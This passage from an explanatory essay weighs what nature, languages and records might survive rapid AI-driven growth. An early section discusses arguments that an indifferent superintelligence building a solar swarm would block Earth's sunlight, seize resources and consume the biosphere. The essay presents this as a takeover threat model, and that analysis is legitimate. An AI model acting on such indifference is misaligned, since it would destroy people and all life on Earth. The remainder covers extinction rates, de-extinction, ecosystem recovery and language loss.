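or about 0.7%. A forum estimate of 0.004% treated the Sun as a point, which removes the first term from h and leaves a beam only a few thousand kilometers wide.

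If the collectors can move, they need to leave only a round gap that follows Earth. The gap takes up πh²/4πa², or about 0.0014%, of the sphere, where h is the gap's radius and a is the sphere's radius.

| What the swarm leaves empty | If the Sun were a point | With the Sun's real width |
|---|---|---|
| A gap that follows Earth | 0.000000045% | 0.0014% |
| A permanent ring | 0.004% | 0.7% |

The ring would also be hard to build. Anything in an ordinary orbit around the Sun crosses the plane of Earth's orbit twice per orbit, so only collectors light enough to hover on the pressure of sunlight could stay out of the ring. Orbiting collectors would have to steer aside or turn edge-on when they passed between Earth and the Sun. They would also need maintenance, since broken collectors drifting into the ring would gradually reduce the sunlight reaching Earth. The swarm would have to direct its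 waste heat away from Earth, which could otherwise receive about as much energy from that heat as it does from the Sun.

More collectors beyond Earth's orbit could recover some of the loss, because most of the light that passes through the gap misses Earth. With enough of them, the loss would fall toward the 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light that Earth uses.

### Why an indifferent AI would not pay

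Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, argued against expecting superintelligences to leave Earth alone because the Solar System is so large. He drew an analogy to Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods businessman, who had about $170 billion. The fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth is equivalent to $77 of that fortune, and Arnault will not give a stranger $77 merely because he can easily afford it.

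The same is true of an AI that has some use for every watt and no interest in Earth. Leaving a gap in the swarm would make it slightly worse off and gain it nothing it wants. Yudkowsky agreed that Arnault could spend the $77 if he wanted to, but said that almost everything depends on whether he wants to. An AI that did care about people would not need a large Solar System to keep them alive. Eight billion human bodies run on about 800 billion watts, a few millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

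In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares adds that living things are a source of energy. A truly indifferent AI would therefore have reason to use up the biosphere as well as block its sunlight.

Some people hope that humans could keep their sunlight by trading with AI. According to the law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky replied that the law doesn't imply that trade is always more profitable than taking what the other side has. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but that work was not always worth the cost of their hay. An AI that could seize Earth's sunlight would leave it to humans only if they used it to make something the AI valued more than what it could make with that sunlight itself.

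Commenters pointed out that Arnault does give to charity, about $100 million by one estimate. Given the Sun's real width, the moving gap corresponds to $2.3 million of his fortune and the ring to $1.3 billion, so his donations are about forty times the amount for the gap but less than the amount for the ring. They still don't support the argument Yudkowsky was attacking, because Arnault chose the causes himself.

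Another commenter thought the comparison should be with someone asking to keep what they already have. Most people would find that much harder to refuse than a request for a gift, but their reluctance comes from caring about other people's claims, and an indifferent AI wouldn't care about those claims.

National parks are a better example for the optimists, because people leave valuable land undeveloped partly for the sake of other species. A commenter noted that Earth probably makes up no larger a share of the Solar System's planetary mass than parks do of Earth's land, and Earth's share is in fact smaller, at about 0.2%. If AI systems trained on human writing pick up even a weak version of this habit of setting land aside, they might spare Earth.

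Critics replied that people mostly protect land with little economic value, do so largely for their own enjoyment, and have driven many species extinct anyway. Others pointed to parks near large American cities, on land that could be very profitable. Parks show that mild concern can be enough when protection requires little sacrifice, but an AI would need to have that concern. It might also find a way to act on it that uses fewer resources, such as keeping digital copies of people or simulating a forest. That might preserve kinds of things, but every individual person, organism and place on Earth would be lost.

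### What people would ask of AI that serves them

Yudkowsky's objection does not apply to an aligned AI, which would leave the gap if the people it worked for wanted one, so the outcome would depend on what they asked for. A commenter on *On Eating the Sun* predicted that under any even vaguely democratic system, most people would want to keep living on Earth in their physical bodies, and concluded that if humans stayed in power, they would probably not dismantle the Sun.

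The prediction about Earth is plausible, since nearly everyone lives here and keeping the planet lit would take only 0.7% of the Sun's output. It is less useful for predicting how people would treat the land. They could insist on daylight and still vote to build over a wetland, so wild places would need their own protection.

Even protecting Earth's sunlight would take an agreement. If thousands of companies each owned a small part of the swarm, no single company's collectors would noticeably darken Earth, and each might leave it to the others to give up the sunlight Earth needs. A rule would have to bind every owner, including those who had left Earth long ago and no longer cared about it.

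Humans might also share the Solar System with an unaligned AI that controls far less than they do, as in Christiano's example. The low price would then help. Arnault won't give away $77, but he would probably sell something he values at $77 for $100. An AI that cared nothing for Earth could likewise sell humans their sunlight, provided they had something to trade and enough power to stop the AI from simply taking it. So even people who only want a living Earth from the future have a reason to want humans to keep their share of influence.

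## How fast species and ecosystems are being lost, and what can be restored

Earth was losing species and wild land long before anyone built powerful AI, so a plan to accumulate first would begin with those losses already under way. It matters how much the plan would add to them and how many a later civilization could undo.

### Counting the threatened and the extinct

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) keeps the Red List, which classifies species by their risk of extinction. By December 2026 it had assessed 180,090 species and judged 50,633 of them, or 28%, to be threatened, according to Tierwelt's *Rote Liste* (2026). Fourteen months earlier, IUCN's *Arctic seals threatened by climate change, birds decline globally* (2025) reported 48,646 threatened species out of 172,620, also 28%. The increase of about 2,000 therefore seems to come mostly from assessing more species,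 and doesn't show that 2,000 more species became threatened in that time.

The 28% isn't a good estimate for all life either, because biologists don't choose which species to assess at random. Our World in Data's *Share of species threatened with extinction* (2026) gives a share only for the few groups in which biologists have assessed more than 80% of known species.

The December update included the first worldwide assessment of freshwater mussels and snails. Of the 5,586 species assessed, 44% are threatened. The share that is extinct is 4%, compared with 0.4% for other freshwater animals. IUCN considers pollution and the removal of water, especially for farming, the greatest threats to them.

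The list of confirmed extinctions is much shorter. Wiens and Saban (2025), in *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*, found 989 extinct species in IUCN's data, going back to about 1500. The list grows slowly. The July 2026 update confirmed the extinction of five marsupials, according to Infobae's *Ya son casi 50.000 las especies amenazadas en la Lista Roja* (2026). Biologists have to search for a species before declaring it extinct, which often takes decades, according to Scientific American's *Why Don’t We Hear about More Species Going Extinct?* The poʻouli, a Hawaiian bird, was last seen in the wild in 2004, and years later IUCN still listed it only as possibly extinct.

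### How biologists estimate the rate

Biologists usually express extinction rates per million species-years. If E species out of N die out over t years, the rate is

E/(N × t) × 1,000,000.

An extinction rate of 1 per million species-years means that a species lasts a million years on average. Fossils suggest that the rate was between 0.1 and 1 before humans, according to *Potential plant extinctions with the loss of the Pleistocene mammoth steppe*.

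The extinction rate is fairly easy to estimate for mammals, because biologists know nearly all the species. *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity* counts about 5,700 living species and 80 that have died out since 1500. That is about 26 extinctions a year for every million species, at least 26 times the natural rate.

The estimated extinction rate for life as a whole depends heavily on how many species are counted. Kristen Saban and John Wiens, biologists then at the University of Arizona, studied 912 extinctions over the past 500 years. Counting the roughly 2 million species in their data gives a rate of 0.9 extinctions per million species per year, which is within the natural range. Counting only the 163,000 species that IUCN had assessed gives a rate of 11. The first figure assumes that no unassessed species has died out, and the second assumes that unassessed species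 have died out as often as assessed ones.

A third approach extrapolates from a well-studied group. In *The Sixth Mass Extinction*, Cowie, Bouchet and Fontaine (2022) used estimates for land snails and slugs to suggest that 150,000 to 260,000 of the 2 million known species may have gone extinct since 1500. That is 150 to 260 extinctions per million species-years, hundreds of times the recorded rate. Extrapolation is a reasonable way to account for species nobody has assessed, but snails on small islands have had unusually heavy losses, and beetles on continents may have lost a much smaller share of their species.

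The natural rate of extinction is uncertain too. In *The greatest extinction event in 66 million years?*, Hatfield, Allen and colleagues point out that paleontologists mostly count genera (groups of related species) rather than species, and mostly those of well-preserved sea creatures. They can usually date fossils only to within hundreds of thousands of years or more, so a sudden burst of extinctions gets averaged with the quiet periods around it and looks slower than it was. Hatfield and colleagues still concluded that present losses are far smaller than those 66 million years ago, when the dinosaurs died out, but have probably surpassed most extinction events since.

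### Whether extinctions have slowed

Saban and Wiens argued in 2025 that extinctions are not accelerating. They found that extinctions among plants, arthropods (insects, spiders and their relatives) and land vertebrates peaked about a century ago and have since declined (summarized in Stolte 2025, *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows*). Most of the lost species lived on islands, where people had introduced rats, pigs, goats and other invasive species. Wiens attributed the decline in extinctions partly to conservation.

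Their study of whole genera found a similar pattern. Since 1500, 102 genera have died out, or 0.45% of those with at least one assessed species. Of the extinct genera, 76% lived only on islands. The worst decades were the 1870s, 1890s and 1900s.

One of several objections came from Robert Cowie and his coauthors, who argued that an earlier article by Wiens and Saban made extinction look rarer by dividing by all known species rather than only those evaluated. Cowie pointed to mollusks, where about 300 of the roughly 6,000 evaluated species, or 5%, are extinct. This objection doesn't apply to the 0.45% in Wiens and Saban's study of genera, because there they divided by assessed genera.

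In Science News' *A sixth mass extinction?*, the ecologists Gerardo Ceballos and Paul Ehrlich argued against measuring loss only by whether a species has any survivors, because a species reduced to one small population still counts as alive but no longer does much for the plants and animals around it. They are right about ecosystems, but for somebody who wants to keep later options open, a small surviving population is worth far more than none.

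Recent extinctions may also be missing from the record because confirmation takes so long, which would make recent decades look better than they were. Wiens and Saban partly tested this by adding 37 genera that IUCN lists as possibly extinct. The three worst decades stayed the same, but some decades between the 1960s and the 2000s looked fairly bad. Their test can't include species that nobody ever described. The University of Vienna's *Shining a Light on "Dark Extinctions"* (2026) describes a proposal by Franz Essl and colleagues that the Red List explicitly recognize undocumented losses, which they believe are the rule rather than the exception.

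A mass extinction is usually defined as the loss of at least 75% of species within 2 million years. *We might not notice a 'mass' extinction*, a 2026 preprint, estimates that at present rates, losses would reach that threshold in 2,604 to 34,808 years. Meanwhile, biologists describe over 13,000 new animal species a year, so the number of known species keeps growing while other species vanish. In 49% of the preprint's scenarios, people would fail to recognize a mass extinction as it happened.

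The slowdown in recorded extinctions is probably real for birds and mammals, which people watch closely, but much less certain for other species. It is also little help in predicting the effects of rapid industrial growth. Saban and Wiens found that past extinctions are a poor guide to present danger, because most threatened species now live on continents and are losing their habitat. Mines, factories and power plants would take more of that habitat. Wiens thinks climate change could still eliminate 30% or 40% of species within a century.

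### Forecasting losses from habitat and risk

Ecologists can estimate what clearing land does from the relationship between area and species. The number of species S in an area A is roughly

S = c × Aᶻ,

where c depends on the region and z is often about 0.25. Clearing half of a forest then leaves 0.5^0.25, or 84%, of its species, and clearing 90% leaves 56%. On this formula, the last tenth of a habitat could keep more than half of its species alive, so for species it matters enormously whether growth stops at 90% of the land or takes everything.

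In 2011 the ecologists Fangliang He and Stephen Hubbell showed that the formula overstates extinctions, because the area people must search to find the first member of a species is smaller than the area they must destroy to kill the last. The formula's forecasts are also hard to check, because species surviving in a small remnant of habitat may take decades to die out.

Researchers can also forecast extinctions from species' Red List categories. *Anthropocene Imperilment of Ancient Diversity and Evolutionary Potential in Terrestrial Vertebrates* converts each category into a chance of extinction within 500 years and projects that 952 to 979 of about 11,000 bird species will go extinct. That is nearly six times as many as IUCN has recorded since 1500. Other projections for the next few hundred years range from 226 to 1,305 bird extinctions. All of these projections would change if people protected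 far more or far less land.

### How quickly forests are going

Tropical primary forest (old forest that people have not recently cleared) holds a large share of the world's land species. The world lost a record 6.7 million hectares of it in 2024, largely to fire. World Resources Institute's *Tropical Rainforest Loss Drops 36% in 2025, but Fires Threaten Global Progress* (2026) reported that the loss fell to 4.3 million hectares in 2025, and that Brazil accounted for much of the improvement. Roughly a billion hectares remain, so the 2025 loss was about 0.4% of the total.

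One year of lower forest loss after a very high one doesn't establish a trend, and the World Resources Institute notes that the 2025 loss was still 46% higher than a decade earlier. The figures come from satellites that detect disturbed tree cover (Global Forest Watch, 2026), so they include both burnt forest that may grow back and land that farmers have cleared permanently.

The Global Coral Reef Monitoring Network estimated that the world lost about 14% of its coral between 2009 and 2018, mainly because the sea became too warm. A reserve can't protect a reef from warm water the way it can protect a forest from clearing.

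### AI's share of the damage today

Nobody knows how much of this damage AI causes. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviewed 1,291 studies, of which 523 dealt with the environment. Energy use and carbon dioxide made up 72% of the environmental research. Fewer than 5% of the environmental studies considered water, and very few looked at materials, land or biodiversity.

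Electricity use gives a rough sense of how much land AI needs. The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that all data centers used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and AI accounted for only part of this. That is an average of about 47 billion watts. If solar farms supplied all of it at 10 watts per square meter, averaged over day and night, they would cover about 470,000 hectares. At the 2025 rate, the tropics lose that much primary forest in six weeks. The solar farms would need that land only once, and most of them would be outside rainforests.

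Generating power for AI probably takes up little land today compared with farming, though this estimate leaves out mines, factories and the warming from burning fossil fuels. Galaz, Schewenius and colleagues (2025) note in *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* that discarded hardware can also release lead, mercury and cadmium into soil and water. They expect AI to increase water use in some places already short of it, both to cool servers and to generate electricity.

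For species loss, where water is used could matter more than how much is used globally. Some freshwater snail species live in only one spring. A data center that drained such a spring would barely change global water use, but it would drive the snail extinct.

AI also helps conservationists find animals in millions of photographs from automatic cameras and rare birds' calls in months of recordings. Google DeepMind said in 2025 that its sound-recognition model had let a laboratory in Hawaii find the calls of honeycreepers, a group of endangered birds, nearly 50 times faster than before. But the birds are dying of malaria carried by mosquitoes, so people still have to control the mosquitoes to protect them.

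Galaz and colleagues see great potential for such research. Google DeepMind helped fund their work and employs two of the contributors, so readers may want to discount their enthusiasm a little. Luna Carmeno and colleagues give another reason for caution. They found that 82% of environmental studies described AI's effects as positive, but most of these looked at specific applications, often ones designed to help the environment. Among studies of wider effects, such as people consuming more when something becomes cheaper, only 53% were positive.

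### Colossal's dire wolves

People who expect wealth and technology to bring species back can point to an animal that made headlines in April 2025. Colossal Biosciences, a company in Texas, announced that it had restored the dire wolf, a large predator that disappeared from the Americas more than 10,000 years ago. It made the animals in five steps:

1. Scientists extracted DNA from a 13,000-year-old tooth and a 72,000-year-old skull, and pieced together much of the dire wolf's genome.
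2. They compared it with the genomes of living relatives and picked out differences that seemed to affect size, build and coat.
3. They took cells from the blood of gray wolves and used gene-editing tools to make 20 changes in 14 genes.
4. They moved the nuclei of edited cells into dog eggs from which they had removed the original nuclei, and grew these into embryos.
5. They placed the embryos in female dogs, which carried the pups until birth.

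Two males were born in October 2024 and a female in January 2025. Fifteen of the 20 edits copied dire wolf DNA. The other five did not, partly because some of the dire wolf's pigment variants might have made a gray wolf deaf or blind. Colossal instead used changes it knew to be safe in wolves to get a pale coat.

The company estimated that the two species' genomes are about 99.5% identical. A wolf genome has about 2.4 billion letters, so half a percent is roughly 12 million differences, and 20 edits cover about one in 600,000 of them. Many of those differences probably have no effect, but nobody knows which ones.

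IUCN's Canid Specialist Group, its experts on wolves, dogs and foxes, concluded that the pups were neither dire wolves nor proxies for them. IUCN uses "proxy" to mean a substitute for a lost species, for example one that could play its part in an ecosystem. An animal with twenty genetic edits would not necessarily hunt or live as dire wolves did, and much of their large prey is extinct too. The group also feared that projects like this might harm living species such as the gray wolf.

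Beth Shapiro, Colossal's chief scientist, at first defended the name by arguing that biologists can define a species by its appearance. That definition is respectable, and it is the only one available for most fossils, but it is less convincing for an animal designed to look like the species, because the resemblance then shows only that the design worked. In May 2025 Shapiro told *New Scientist* that the animals were cloned gray wolves with 20 edits, and that it was not possible to bring back something identical to a lost species.

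A richer civilization with better tools might overcome some of these limits, for example by making millions of edits instead of 20. But it could not add DNA sequences that had decayed too far to read, and it would have no living dire wolf to compare with the result.

### What frozen cells and genomes keep

Frozen living cells preserve far more than old bones do. In 1988 conservationists froze cells from a black-footed ferret named Willa. Before Willa was cloned, all living black-footed ferrets descended from seven other animals. Scientists produced a clone of her in 2020, and another clone gave birth in 2024, so genetic variation that the species had lost for over 30 years is now returning.

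Cloning failed to bring back the Pyrenean ibex, a wild goat. Scientists took skin cells from the last one, a female named Celia, before she died in 2000. A clone born in 2003 died within minutes from a lung defect. Even a healthy clone would have been female, with no male to breed with, because Celia's cells contained no Y chromosome.

The number of animals sampled therefore matters a great deal. Cells from n unrelated individuals keep, on average, a fraction

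1 − 1/(2n)

of a population's genetic diversity, in the sense of how often two randomly chosen copies of a gene differ. One animal keeps 50%, ten keep 95% and fifty keep 99%. Rare variants need bigger samples. If 1% of the copies of a gene carry some useful mutation, ten animals have only an 18% chance of including it, and fifty have a 63% chance. A variant that protects against a future disease might well be one of the rare ones.

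A genome sequence preserves less than a cell does, because it records the order of the DNA letters but not the cell machinery that reads them. Recreating an animal from its sequence would require an egg and usually a womb from a close relative, and some species have no close relatives left. Most known species have also not been sequenced. The Earth BioGenome Project, an international effort to sequence every known animal, plant and fungus, had produced genomes for only a few thousand species by the end of 2024.

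Cells and genetic sequences don't contain what animals learn from each other. Young whooping cranes learn their migration route by following older birds. When conservationists raised cranes in captivity for a new population, pilots in ultralight aircraft had to lead them south. That worked because people knew where the cranes should go, which they wouldn't know for a species that vanished before anyone studied it.

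Many animals also depend on microbes that cannot be recreated from the animal's own DNA. A young koala eats a special form of its mother's droppings, which supplies the gut bacteria it needs to digest eucalyptus leaves. A koala cloned after the species went extinct would have the genes for this diet but would lack the bacteria, unless someone had frozen them too.

Seeds are easier to store, but the seeds of some plants die if they dry out, so ordinary seed banks cannot keep them. Researchers at Kew Gardens estimated in 2018 that this applies to about 36% of critically endangered plant species.

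The largest gap is the species that nobody has found. Carné, Sánchez-Vialas and colleagues (2026), in *Croaking for haste*, note that most of Earth's diversity remains undescribed and that conservation laws typically cover only described species. Biologists now describe 13,110 animal species a year, and that number rises by about 77 each year. If five million animal species are still unknown, describing them all at this pace would take some 230 years. AI may speed up this work considerably, but it might also speed up construction in the forests where undescribed species live.

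### How fully ecosystems recover

Forests and wetlands often come back without any cloning, if people leave them alone. They seldom come back completely within the time that anyone has watched them. In 2017 the ecologist David Moreno-Mateos and colleagues combined data from 3,035 plots around the world that were recovering from damage such as farming, logging, mining and oil spills. They compared each with undamaged or pre-damage conditions:

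| What they measured | Average shortfall during recovery |
|---|---|
| Number of organisms | 46–51% |
| Diversity of species | 27–33% |
| Carbon cycling | 32–42% |
| Nitrogen cycling | 31–41% |

These are averages over the recovery period, so they don't prove that the ecosystems will never catch up. Moreno-Mateos and colleagues called the shortfall a recovery debt. Even a forest that eventually recovers in full has spent decades holding less life than it otherwise would, and later restoration can't undo that loss.

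Lourens Poorter and colleagues reported in 2021 that tropical forests regrowing on abandoned farmland reached 78% of old-growth values, averaged over twelve measures, after only 20 years. Soil recovered within about a decade, but the total mass of trees and the mix of species took more than 120 years.

Most of those sites were near old forest, so birds and bats could carry seeds in. A forest regrowing on a continent covered with factories would have no old forest nearby. People would have to bring in every species, including fungi and insects whose importance they might discover only when the trees failed to thrive.

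Spending more on restoration seems to help less than one might hope. In 2018 Holly Jones and colleagues reviewed 400 studies and found that, on the whole, active restoration did not bring faster or fuller recovery than ending the damage. This may be partly because people tend to intervene at the worst sites. The result also reflects today's methods, and a civilization with millions of careful robots might do much better, though it would still have to wait centuries for trees to grow old.

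### What a richer civilization could reverse

The best recoveries so far began with surviving animals. Hunters had wiped out the Arabian oryx, a desert antelope, in the wild by the 1970s, but some survived in captivity. Nitnaware (2026) reports in *Sei whale rebounds, once-extinct-in-the-wild Arabian oryx edges towards recovery* that more than 1,200 adults now live in the wild again. The sei whale needed even less help. Its numbers grew from around 15,000 adults to around 45,000 after most whaling stopped in the 1970s, but they are still 50% to 70% below the 1956 level.

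These are exceptions for now. The University of Cambridge reports that six times as many species are declining as improving. But the methods are cheap by the standards of a very rich society, and they would work for many more species if someone paid for them. How much else such a society could restore would depend mostly on what its predecessors had kept:

| What people kept | What later wealth could probably do | What would stay lost |
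|---|---|---|
| A living population | Breed it and return it to the wild | Variation it had already lost |
| Frozen cells from dozens of individuals, with a close relative still alive | Clone them and rebuild a population | Learned behavior, and microbes that nobody stored |
| A good genome sequence | Edit a relative's cells to match it | Any certainty that the animal was right |
| Bones with damaged DNA | Make an animal with some of the same traits | Most of the species |
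| Nothing | Make something new | The species |

Only the top row describes something people already do routinely. The other rows depend, to varying degrees, on advances in biology that nobody has made yet. Even complete success would leave open whether a rebuilt forest was worth as much as the original.

Saving what these methods require would be a small project compared with the accumulation plan. Collectors would freeze cells or seeds from at least fifty individuals of each species where they could, along with samples of gut and soil microbes. They would film and record animals in the wild so that later keepers would know what to teach. They could also freeze whole insect traps and soil cores unsorted, so that later biologists could identify any undescribed species in them. They would leave some of each habitat standing, because a living remnant preserves behavior, microbes and unknown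 species together, and supplies seeds for the land around it.

Someone would then have to look after the collection until people decided, perhaps for a thousand years. If a frozen store has a 0.1% chance of being destroyed in any year, its chance of lasting a thousand years is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Three separate stores would give a 75% chance that at least one survived, and the odds would be far better if the custodians replaced any lost store from the others. Seed collectors have already had to do this. When the war in Syria cut researchers off from a major seed bank near Aleppo, they withdrew duplicates from the vault on Svalbard, in the Norwegian Arctic, grew new plants in Lebanon and Morocco, and sent fresh seeds back to the vault.

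## How fast languages, cultures and records are being lost, and what can be recovered

Once people stop speaking a language, only records of it remain, because a language can't be stored like seeds in a seed bank. Cultures also need people to practice them, but books and web pages can outlast their authors if somebody looks after them.

### How many languages are endangered

A language becomes endangered when parents stop passing it on to their children, even if many adults still speak it. In February 2026 Al Jazeera's *Where are the most endangered languages in the world?* gave counts from Ethnologue, a reference work on the world's languages. Of 7,159 living languages, 3,193 (about 45%) are endangered. Ethnologue also lists 454 languages as extinct and 337 as dormant, meaning they have no proficient speakers but still have some social use.

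A language with few speakers isn't always endangered. Neko and Mato, in Papua New Guinea, have hundreds of speakers each but are not considered endangered, while Domari has over a quarter of a million speakers and is endangered because too few children learn it.

Cultures are harder to count, partly because the boundaries between them are unclear. UNESCO keeps a list of practices that need urgent safeguarding, but governments nominate the entries, so its length depends heavily on which governments apply.

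### Forecasting which languages will fall silent

*Global predictors of language endangerment and the future of linguistic diversity* (Bromham, Dinnage and colleagues, 2021), the most thorough forecast, covers 6,511 spoken languages and rates 37% of them as threatened or worse, including some that already had no first-language speakers. Ethnologue covers a different set of languages, so its figure of 45% doesn't show that endangerment has risen by eight points since then.

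They first tested 51 variables, including number of speakers, land use, climate and education policy, to find what endangered languages have in common. They fitted a model to part of the data and checked it against the rest. The best model explained 34% of the variation in endangerment. Languages with few first-language speakers were most at risk. More roads nearby and more years of schooling also went with greater endangerment. Contact with other languages did not, and languages that border many others tended to be safer, perhaps because people there grow up speaking several.

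National income and life expectancy had no consistent link with language endangerment, so wealth may not harm small languages if it arrives without the things that draw people away from them. But an industrial explosion that put mines and power plants across New Guinea would bring roads, outsiders and jobs in a larger language. The findings are also correlations from a period when economies grew by a few percent a year, so they are a weak guide to much faster growth.

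Bromham and colleagues based their forecast of losses on which generations still speak each language and how long those people will live. A language with 2,000 speakers, all aged 50 or older, will have no first-language speakers within 50 years if nobody lives past 100 and nobody teaches it to children. The same calculation for all the languages that children are no longer reliably learning suggests that the rate of loss will at least triple within 40 years. By 2100, at least 1,500 languages would have no first-language speakers, up from about 310, which is an average loss of about 15 a year.

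The forecast assumes that every language children now learn reliably will stay safe, which could make it too low, and that nobody will step in to protect languages, which could make it too high. For example, the model predicts a further decline for Alutiiq, in Alaska, where the community has begun a revival program that may prevent it. The forecast also doesn't account for AI.

About a third of the 1,500 languages have little or no documentation, but most still have living speakers. If recording one properly cost a million dollars (an invented figure), recording all 500 or so would cost about half a billion. Governments spend very little on this. According to Australian National University's *1,500 endangered languages at high risk*, Australia spent $20.89 a year on languages for each Indigenous person, compared with $69.30 in Canada and $296.44 in New Zealand.

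### What disappears with a language

Even a good dictionary misses much of a language, because grammars differ in what they require speakers to say. In Tuyuca, spoken in the northwest Amazon, a verb ending shows how the speaker knows something, for example by seeing it, hearing it or being told. An English translation can include this information, but English speakers don't have to keep track of it in every sentence.

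Knowledge can disappear too. In 2021 the ecologists Rodrigo Cámara-Leret and Jordi Bascompte compiled 12,495 medicinal plant uses known to speakers of 236 Indigenous languages. The share recorded in only one language was 91% in northwest Amazonia, 84% in New Guinea and 73% in North America. The study did not test whether the remedies work, and fieldworkers may have missed uses that several peoples share. People can also keep using a plant after they change languages. Still, a remedy that only one community knows and nobody has written down depends on that community handing it on.

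Bo, a language of the Andaman Islands, lost its last fluent speaker, Boa Sr, in 2010. Study International's *11 severely endangered languages in the world* lists healing methods, oral histories and environmental knowledge among what disappeared with it. The linguist Anvita Abbi had recorded Boa Sr's songs and stories, so some of this survives, but only what Boa Sr shared while Abbi was there.

Families sometimes have good reason to switch to a national language at home, such as access to better jobs, and outsiders should not tell them to stay poor for the sake of linguistic diversity. But people can learn a widely spoken language without giving up a small one, and many speak both. Children taught partly in their first language usually do better at school without falling behind in the national language.

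### Whether AI draws people toward large languages

AI models learn mostly from text, and most languages have very little of it. Global PIQA, a test released in October 2025 by 335 researchers from 65 countries, covers 116 languages and dialects. Speakers wrote questions about everyday physical tasks, each with one right and one wrong answer, and many involved local foods or customs. The best models did well overall, but their accuracy was up to 37 percentage points lower in some languages with little text. A model with a 37-point gap scores at most 63% in the weaker language, where guessing would score 50%. Newer models may have narrowed the gap, but the test leaves out thousands of languages.

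If an AI tutor explains fractions well in Spanish and badly in Quechua, a child who speaks both will probably use Spanish. Over many years, such choices could weaken a language, much as schooling in a national language seems to. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence that AI has led people to stop speaking a language.

Poor AI output can also spoil the text that later models learn from. Volunteers on four African-language editions of Wikipedia told the journalist Jacob Judah that 40% to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations (*MIT Technology Review*, September 2025). Wikipedia is one of the largest sources of text in many small languages, so new translation systems learn from the mistakes of earlier ones. Kenneth Wehr, who ran the Greenlandic edition, found that people who didn't speak the language had written nearly all of it, and he eventually asked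 Wikipedia to close it.

Even within a widely spoken language, AI may make people from different cultures write more alike. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports an experiment in which 60 Indians and 58 Americans completed four short writing tasks in English. They described a favorite food, celebrity and festival, and wrote to their boss asking for leave. About half, chosen at random, saw suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o as they typed. The most common suggestions included pizza and sushi for the food task and Christmas for the festival task.

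The researchers measured how similar the essays were, on a scale where identical texts score 1. The average similarity between an Indian and an American essay on the same topic was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it. The suggestions moved Indians' writing toward Americans' natural style more than the reverse. They also made essays more alike within each country. On average, AI-suggested text made up 53% of Indians' essays and 42% of Americans'.

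The change in similarity is modest, and the study covers one session with a model that is now old. It measured how people write while using autocomplete, but not whether they write differently afterwards, and a suggestion of Christmas is unlikely to stop anyone from celebrating Diwali. But if hundreds of millions of people write with these tools every day, most new text will contain the model's patterns, and later readers and models will learn from it.

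### AI tools for recording and teaching

AI can also help people save languages. A linguist may need 40 hours or more to transcribe and check one hour of speech in a little-studied language, so a thousand hours of recordings would take one person about 20 years. In November 2025 Meta released Omnilingual ASR, a system that turns speech into text in over 1,600 languages, including around 500 that no such system had covered before. In tests, it got fewer than 10% of characters wrong in 78% of the languages, but in only about a third of those with less than ten hours of training audio. The most endangered languages tend to be in that group.

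Translation systems can work from very little material. Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, has fewer than 200 speakers and is almost absent from the internet. In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues gave language models a Kalamang grammar book and asked them to translate with it. The models could do so to some degree, which suggested that they could learn a language from a linguist's explanations. In 2025 Seth Aycock and colleagues tested the book's explanations and its translated example sentences separately, and found that nearly all the improvement came from the examples. Someone with a month left to work with an elderly speaker might therefore do more for future translation software by collecting thousands of translated sentences than by refining a written grammar.

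A program that can hold a conversation in an endangered language would help learners who live far from any fluent speaker, but it would have to be accurate. A child who learns from a program's mistakes may have nobody at home to correct them, and the Greenlandic Wikipedia shows how easily bad text accumulates when few people can check it. Fluent speakers therefore need to test such programs, which is possible only while some speakers are still alive.

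### Web pages that vanish

Written records disappear quickly too. Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* (2024) sampled just under a million web pages that had existed between 2013 and 2023 and checked whether they still opened in October 2023. A quarter were gone, including 38% of those from 2013. The study counted a page as gone only if it returned one of nine error codes that show a page or its server no longer exists or works. Most of the missing pages had been on websites that still worked, so the sites' owners had probably deleted or moved them.

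A page that disappears from its own website can survive in an archive. For the Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026), researchers searched the Wayback Machine, the archive's collection of saved web pages, for the addresses in Pew's wider data, which also included news, government and Wikipedia links.

| What happened to the page | Share of 5.4 million pages |
|---|---|
| Still online, and archived | 56% |
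| Still online, but not archived | 18% |
| Gone, but archived | 16% |
| Gone, with no copy in the Wayback Machine | 10% |

The Internet Archive did worse with older pages. About 15% of the pages from 2013 were gone but saved in the archive, and about 23% were gone with no copy there. It did much better for the last three years of the sample, but partly because of how Pew chose the pages. Pew took its general sample from Common Crawl, another web archive, and the Internet Archive has since imported Common Crawl's recent collections.

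The 10% figure is a count of pages and doesn't measure their importance. Many vanished pages were probably advertisements or duplicates that nobody will miss. Others may have held the only account of a village election or of a small company's accidents. Few people can tell which pages a historian will want in 300 years, so archives try to save as much as they can.

### Publishers blocking the Internet Archive

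Most of this decay has ordinary causes, such as people deleting old pages or no longer paying for a website. AI has recently added another cause, as some news publishers now block the Internet Archive because they fear that AI companies will take articles from it instead of paying for them. Robert Hahn of *The Guardian* said in Engadget's *Publishers are blocking the Internet Archive* that many AI businesses want "readily available, structured databases of content", and a web archive fits that description reasonably well.

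Deck and Tameez (2026), in *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access*, checked the files in which websites tell automated programs what they may collect. In January, 241 news sites in their sample disallowed at least one program linked to the Internet Archive. By May the number was 382, of which 342 were local news outlets. Part of the increase came from Deck and Tameez adding more sites and programs to their list. Some publishers also blocked a program that the archive says it doesn't use. Still, many of the sites belong to five of the seven largest local news publishers in the United States.

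No publisher had confirmed to them that an AI company had taken its articles through the Wayback Machine. Mark Graham, who runs it, argues in The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine* that publishers are blocking the wrong thing. He says the risk comes from AI companies downloading saved pages, which the archive already limits, not from the archive saving them. Publishers may doubt that those limits would stop a determined company, and they have good reason to protect their income, since an outlet that goes bankrupt produces no more journalism to archive.

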